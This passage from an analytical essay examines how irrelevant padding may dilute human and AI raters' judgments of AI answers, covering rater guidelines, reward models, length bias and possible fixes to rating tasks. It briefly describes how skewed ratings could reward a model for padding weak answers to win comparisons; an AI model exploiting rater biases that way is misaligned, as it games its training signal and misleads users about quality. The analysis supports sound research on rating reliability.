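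Dilution is a good example of the last of these. The 1989 experiment met most of the conditions, since the students learned about the interview before they saw any evidence, didn't know the interviewer's opinion of Robert, and expected to discuss how they had used the information. They thought in more complex ways, and their predictions became much less extreme. In Glover's study, auditors with less time had less opportunity to think about irrelevant material, and diluted less. This suggests that some of the work people do when they have more time goes into finding uses for material they should have ignored. Time pressure isn't generally a good way to improve an audit, though, and Perry cites several studies in which it made auditors less effective.

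An audience interested in accuracy was the condition that the 1989 experiment met least well, because students were told the interview was about how people use information. They would have had a better reason to ignore Robert's tennis when predicting his grades if the interviewer had planned to compare their predictions with his actual grades and ask what each detail had contributed.

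## People who rate AI answers and are told to be thorough

People who score or compare AI answers can seldom check their judgments against anything like Robert's real grades, because companies hire them mainly for questions without an answer key, such as which of two explanations is clearer. Employers can't easily tell whether a rating is right either, so they check how raters work, using long guidelines, written justifications and comparisons with other raters. Raters are therefore accountable mostly for their process, like the students in 1989 who expected an interview and diluted their predictions the most.

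AI answers often contain padding, material that doesn't help answer the question. An answer might restate the question or add background that nobody wanted. If padding affects raters the way the tennis affected those students, asking raters to be thorough could make them worse at telling good answers from poor ones.

### What raters are told

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the guidelines NVIDIA used to collect about 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters. Each rater reads a conversation and two possible replies, then scores each reply from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness. The rater also says whether one reply is slightly better, better or much better than the other. Raters must justify each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words, with as much detail as possible, and each preference in another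 10 to 50 words. They may look up facts with a search engine but may not use AI tools.

Padding counts as a fault under these guidelines. Raters tick a box if a reply contains irrelevant information, and lower the clarity score the more of it there is. The top helpfulness score is for replies with no unnecessary information. Length alone should not normally affect which reply raters prefer, but if two replies seem tied, they should slightly prefer the shorter one.

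Search Engine Land's *Apple's Preference Ranking Guidelines* describes a leaked 170-page document from January 2025 with similar rules. Apple's raters score concision separately and look for "distractions", which include filler and irrelevant background. The rating software blocks the top satisfaction score for an overly verbose answer. But that score also depends on whether the answer covers everything important and offers "nice-to-have extras", so raters have to decide whether a paragraph is an extra or a distraction.

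Some raters get much less guidance. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk $0.01 per comparison and asked them to balance helpfulness against appropriate length according to the vector (0.7071, 0.7071). At that rate, workers have little reason to read both answers closely. Thoroughness, if it causes any dilution, is more likely to do so among raters like NVIDIA's, who have to explain themselves at length.

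### How employers check the ratings

Most checks compare raters with one another. In NVIDIA's project, three to five people rated each pair. The researchers kept the three preferences that agreed most, and discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3. Agreement among the remaining ratings was 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For an earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), agreement was low at first but improved after the researchers clarified the guidelines, kept only the closest ratings and removed the work of people who consistently disagreed with others.

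Comparing raters with one another can catch careless ones, but it can't reveal an error that most raters share. If padding pulls nearly everyone's ratings toward the middle, the raters will still agree, and someone who ignores the padding may look unreliable. These checks also make hedging safer, since a rater who always answers "slightly better" will seldom be far from the others.

Employers may also have other effects on how strongly raters express their preferences. One company managed NVIDIA's English-language and coding raters, who mostly gave clear preferences. Another managed the raters for other languages, whose overall preferences clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their raters differently, though the multilingual questions may also have been easier, so that the replies differed less in quality.

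### How ratings become a training signal

Developers often use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the commonly used Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores, *a* and *b*:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal scores give 50%, and larger gaps bring the probability closer to 100%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the raters' choices as well as possible. Developers then train the AI model to write answers that get high scores. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that leading models learn from millions of such comparisons, either in this way or through direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model. A tendency that many raters share can therefore influence answers to questions that no rater saw.

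### Two possible speakers

The experimenter was the only speaker in most dilution experiments, but a rater deals with two possible speakers. The model wrote the answer, and the employer chose to send it to the rater with instructions.

Raters have little reason to assume that the model included everything for a purpose, because their job is to check whether it did. Similarly, students gave little weight to sentences that a computer had supposedly picked at random. If raters presume that padding is relevant, their employer is a more likely reason than the model. An instruction to assess every part of an answer implies that every part deserves an opinion. The announcement in 1989 of an interview about how people use information may have had the same effect.

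NVIDIA, by contrast, warns raters that replies can contain useless material and gives them a checkbox to record it. This warning is more specific than the one in the 1989 experiment, so the conversational account predicts little dilution among raters who follow the guidelines. The similarity account predicts that dilution will persist, because a padded answer looks less like a typical excellent or terrible answer even after the rater has ticked the box.

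Raters know before they read that they will have to justify their ratings, just as the students in 1989 knew they would be interviewed. But the students had to guess what the interviewer wanted, whereas raters have pages of official criteria. The criteria also give raters a ready reason to ignore a useless paragraph, which should reduce dilution if Mercier is right that people need such a reason.

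A more basic difference is that padding is part of what raters are judging. Robert's tennis had no bearing on his grades, but a useless paragraph really does make an answer slightly worse. A lower score for a padded answer may therefore be correct. Raters may also simply like longer answers, and the three possibilities lead to different patterns:

| What raters do | Effect of padding on a good answer's score | Effect of padding on a poor answer's score |
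|---|---|---|
| Dilute | Falls | Rises |
| Favor length | Rises | Rises |
| Treat padding as a fault | Falls | Falls |

If researchers pad only good answers, a drop in scores could come from dilution or from a justified penalty for padding. If they pad only poor answers, a rise in scores could come from dilution or from a liking for length. They need to pad both and measure the gap between the scores. Dilution shrinks that gap, whereas a penalty or a liking for length leaves it the same if it changes both scores by the same amount.

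### How much a smaller gap could matter

As an illustration, suppose the better of two answers leads by 1.5 in the formula above, so that 82% of raters prefer it. In the 1989 grade task, irrelevant details left about 55% of the extremity of unaccountable students' predictions and 18% for accountable students. The table shows what would happen if the same shares of the quality gap survived padding:

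| Share of the gap that survives | Remaining gap | One rater picks the better answer | A majority of three raters picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 | 82% | 91% |
| 55% | 0.82 | 69% | 78% |
| 18% | 0.27 | 57% | 60% |

This assumes that both answers contain the same amount of padding and that the three raters judge independently. It also assumes that percentages from groups of 20 people who predicted grades apply to a very different task, and that last assumption may well be wrong.

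The starting gap of 1.5 is fairly realistic, at least for ordinary users' preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. People who pick their usual favorite 80% of the time would repeat their choices at that rate (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), and 80% corresponds to a gap of about 1.4.

When both answers are equally padded, most raters still choose the better one. A reward model would learn the right order but would need more comparisons. Unequal padding could do more harm. Suppose two poor answers score −1 and −2, where 0 is average, and only the worse one contains padding. If the padding leaves it only 18% as far from the average, its score rises to −0.36, and it beats the better one 65% of the time instead of 27%. If two good answers score 1 and 2 and only the better one contains padding,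 its score drops to 0.36 and it usually loses. Ratings like these would reward a model for padding its weak answers and keeping its strong ones short.

### Raters often favor longer answers

The clearest evidence about length counts against dilution, at least for good answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalyzed the public PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. They compared answers to the same prompt and controlled for which model wrote them. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, the strongest association of any feature they measured. People also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative.

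Much of the extra length was probably useful. Half of the answers had about 57 words or fewer, and at that length a few more sentences often add information. When people compared two answers from the same model later in a conversation, an answer one standard deviation longer scored only 1.84 points higher. The participants also rated as ordinary users, without an employer's rubric.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested length more directly. The researchers used an AI model to write legal documents at three levels of quality and asked 51 practicing lawyers to judge them. The better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, so the researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons with a new version of the weaker document that was longer than the better one. The lawyers then preferred the better document 43.7% of the time, down from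 70.3% originally.

To estimate how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues assumed that it helped the better document at first and hurt it equally after the switch:

preference before = 50% + quality + length

preference after = 50% + quality − length

Length then accounts for 13.3 percentage points and everything else for 7.0. If the two documents had been equally long, the lawyers would have preferred the better one about 57% of the time. The new versions may also have contained more useful analysis, so part of the length effect could reflect quality.

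This result doesn't rule out dilution. Padding a weak document should make it look closer to average, which would also bring the preference closer to 50%. Dilution couldn't easily make a weak document beat an excellent one, but with only 12 lawyers, 43.7% may not be reliably below 50%. Padding the better document would have been the most useful test, because dilution and a liking for length would then have opposite effects.

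Models trained on human ratings can pick up the raters' preference for long answers. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement models gained from training on human preferences. So far, the evidence for this effect on AI training is much better than the evidence for dilution.

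### Reading quickly and reading closely

People who don't read everything may favor length partly as a shortcut. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison, although half of the pairs differed in length by about 600 words or more. They saw each document in two comparisons, but they still can't have studied every paragraph. Yang and colleagues suggest that favoring longer documents may be one reason the comparisons were so quick.

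Closer reading could remove this shortcut but introduce dilution. The same lawyers also scored some documents against detailed rubrics, which took a median of 4.73 minutes per document. Rubric scores put the better document ahead in 54.2% of pairs, compared with 66.9% for direct comparisons. This gap does not prove that a more thorough process weakens judgment. The rubrics may have measured the wrong things, since Yang and colleagues found that documents of different quality tied on about three-quarters of the individual criteria. Direct comparisons also benefited because longer documents were nearly always better. For documents of equal length, the estimate falls to 57%, not far above the rubrics' 54.2%, although it comes from a smaller set of comparisons.

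Whether raters compare answers or score them one at a time could also matter. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), adding an explanation, even a fake one, to an AI answer increased trust when people ranked answers side by side, but not when they rated each answer separately. Seeing answers side by side may make it more noticeable that one contains more, whereas participants in most dilution experiments saw one description at a time. Many raters both compare and score answers, so padding could dilute an answer's individual score while still helping it in the direct comparison.

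### What written justifications do

Nobody appears to have tested whether accountability increases dilution among people who rate AI answers, though related studies have measured other effects of asking raters for reasons. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* reports on 10,000 judgments of how relevant web pages were to a search. Judgments were more reliable when workers had to give a rationale, and experienced workers needed almost no extra time. This is a good argument for short rationales. But these workers were judging relevance itself, so a useless passage was less likely to distract them than it might be to distract someone judging overall quality.

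Justifications also don't reliably show whether padding influenced a rater. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used an AI model to classify the reasons its raters gave. About 90% of the justifications mentioned qualities close to those in the guidelines, and only 5.9% mentioned style. The paper took this as a sign that its guidance had kept raters focused on substance. However, raters knew which reasons the guidelines approved of, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that someone influenced by length may sincerely describe the longer answer as more informative.

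People may defend a choice they didn't make. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that raters did not notice when researchers swapped their preferences. A rater who accepts the wrong answer as their own choice probably can't reliably tell whether an irrelevant paragraph changed a score by half a point.

An experiment on accountability could be fairly small. Researchers could take pairs of answers where experts agree on which is better, and add the same amount of padding to both answers in half of the pairs. Some raters would expect to justify their choices in writing, while others would only choose. If padding reduced correct choices to 57% among raters who expected to justify them and 69% among the others, as in the illustration, about 250 judgments of padded pairs in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The researchers would need somewhat more judgments if each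 rater made many of them, and more still if the true effect were smaller, but NVIDIA's project collected over 100,000.

### AI judges and irrelevant text

Developers increasingly use AI models as raters too, and several researchers have tested how padding affects them. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, nearly three times as long but with no new facts. The bias score was the share of pairs in which a model chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one:

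| AI judge | Bias toward the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

All five models usually preferred a complete answer to one that had been cut short, so GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 weren't just choosing whatever was brief. Soumik also had the models reason step by step or score the answers on a rubric before giving a verdict, but neither method reduced the bias toward length in every model. These are older models, and their differences suggest that developers should test whichever judge they use. The two answers in each pair were meant to be equally good, so the experiment can't show whether padding shrinks a difference in quality.

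*When to Stop Asking* (2026) describes something closer to dilution. Five models judged whether a medical case contained enough information to determine the answer. Irrelevant text made all five less likely to say that it did, even though the correct answer hadn't changed. Letting the models reason first greatly reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, still showed it when the irrelevant passages were longer. This is the reverse of the 1989 result, in which students who thought in more complex ways showed more dilution.

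Other studies found small effects. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), an AI judge checked answers for errors against a source. Hiding the source among 2 to 10 irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors it found by 2 to 5 percentage points. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that completely irrelevant context barely changed the accuracy of most AI safety judges. Meaningless padding didn't sway the scoring system in *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), which generally gave lower scores to answers with duplicated text.

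AI judges therefore react differently to irrelevant material. Their results can't establish what human raters do, because the prospect of an interview isn't what makes a model reason before answering. But they suggest a practical check on human raters. If people and a padding-resistant AI judge agree on concise pairs but disagree on padded ones, the employer has good reason to look at how people are handling the padding.

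### Changing the rating task

The easiest change is to add one sentence telling raters that answers may contain useless material and that they need not find a purpose for every paragraph. The evidence for such a warning is Igou and Bless's product experiment, which Kemmelmeier disputes. Guidelines like NVIDIA's already imply the warning. The instructions should at least be consistent. *TrustJudge* (2025), for example, uses a prompt that tells AI judges to consider "depth" and "level of detail" but not to let length influence them.

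Some indirect evidence supports telling raters that brevity matters. Chen and colleagues found that people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. But those people already wanted brevity, and an employer's instruction may not have the same effect on someone who likes detail.

Scoring padding as a fault gives developers a direct reason to train models that write less of it, which would eventually leave raters with less to ignore. But it doesn't undo dilution in the meantime. If padding has shrunk two answers' scores to 0.41 and −0.41, taking 0.3 off both leaves the gap between them unchanged. Apple's rule could even narrow the gap, because it bars an excellent but wordy answer from the top score and has no effect on a poor one. A separate padding score avoids this problem, provided that raters don't also subtract for padding when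 they judge correctness or helpfulness. The main drawback is that raters may mark useful caveats as padding, and models may then learn to leave them out.

Having raters strike out padding before they judge is the remedy that worked in Kemmelmeier's small experiments, but it takes a lot of time. Replies in NVIDIA's dataset average about 1,700 characters, so a pair contains about 570 words. Reading a pair carefully one more time might take around two and a half minutes. With three raters on each of 40,000 pairs, the extra reading would take about 5,000 hours.

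One person could instead strike out the padding for all the raters of a pair, which would cut the extra time to about a third. The raters would never see the padding, so it couldn't dilute their scores. But a mistaken deletion would affect all their ratings, and deleting a warning from a medical answer could change which reply is better. A second editor could check the deletions on such questions. The employer would also have to score the padding separately, or the model would learn that padding carries no penalty.

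Rewarding accuracy on items with known answers would move raters toward outcome accountability. In Chang and colleagues' tournament, outcome accountability produced better forecasts than process accountability. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) examines bonuses for raters who do well on such items. It recommends items that look ordinary but have very certain answers, and found that these revealed raters' behavior better than standard attention checks. Telling raters how accurate they are may also help. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* compares standard quality methods on a task in which workers drew boxes around objects in images. The only method that improved the results was using known-answer items to show workers how accurate they were.

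Pairs in which the better answer is very certain can hide dilution. Suppose the better answer in a known pair leads by 4, so that 98% of raters choose it. If padding leaves 55% of that gap, 90% still choose it, and nearly everyone appears to be doing well. The same raters would get only 69% right on the closer pairs in the illustration. Employers should therefore include some harder pairs that experts have examined carefully, and show the padded and unpadded versions to different raters. Lower accuracy on the padded versions would reveal the problem directly, whatever reasons the raters gave.

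Expert time is the largest cost of known items. Yang and colleagues valued the lawyers' work on 30 tasks at about $48,500, yet these lawyers agreed with the majority of their colleagues on which quality level was better only 66.2% of the time. Known items are much cheaper in mathematics or programming, where a computer can often check the answer. They can't cover matters of taste, so people who rate stories or personal advice would still be held accountable mainly for how they reach their judgments. For those raters, a short justification naming the one or two things that decided their preference might be safer than a long one, which encourages comments on every paragraph, though nobody has compared the two.
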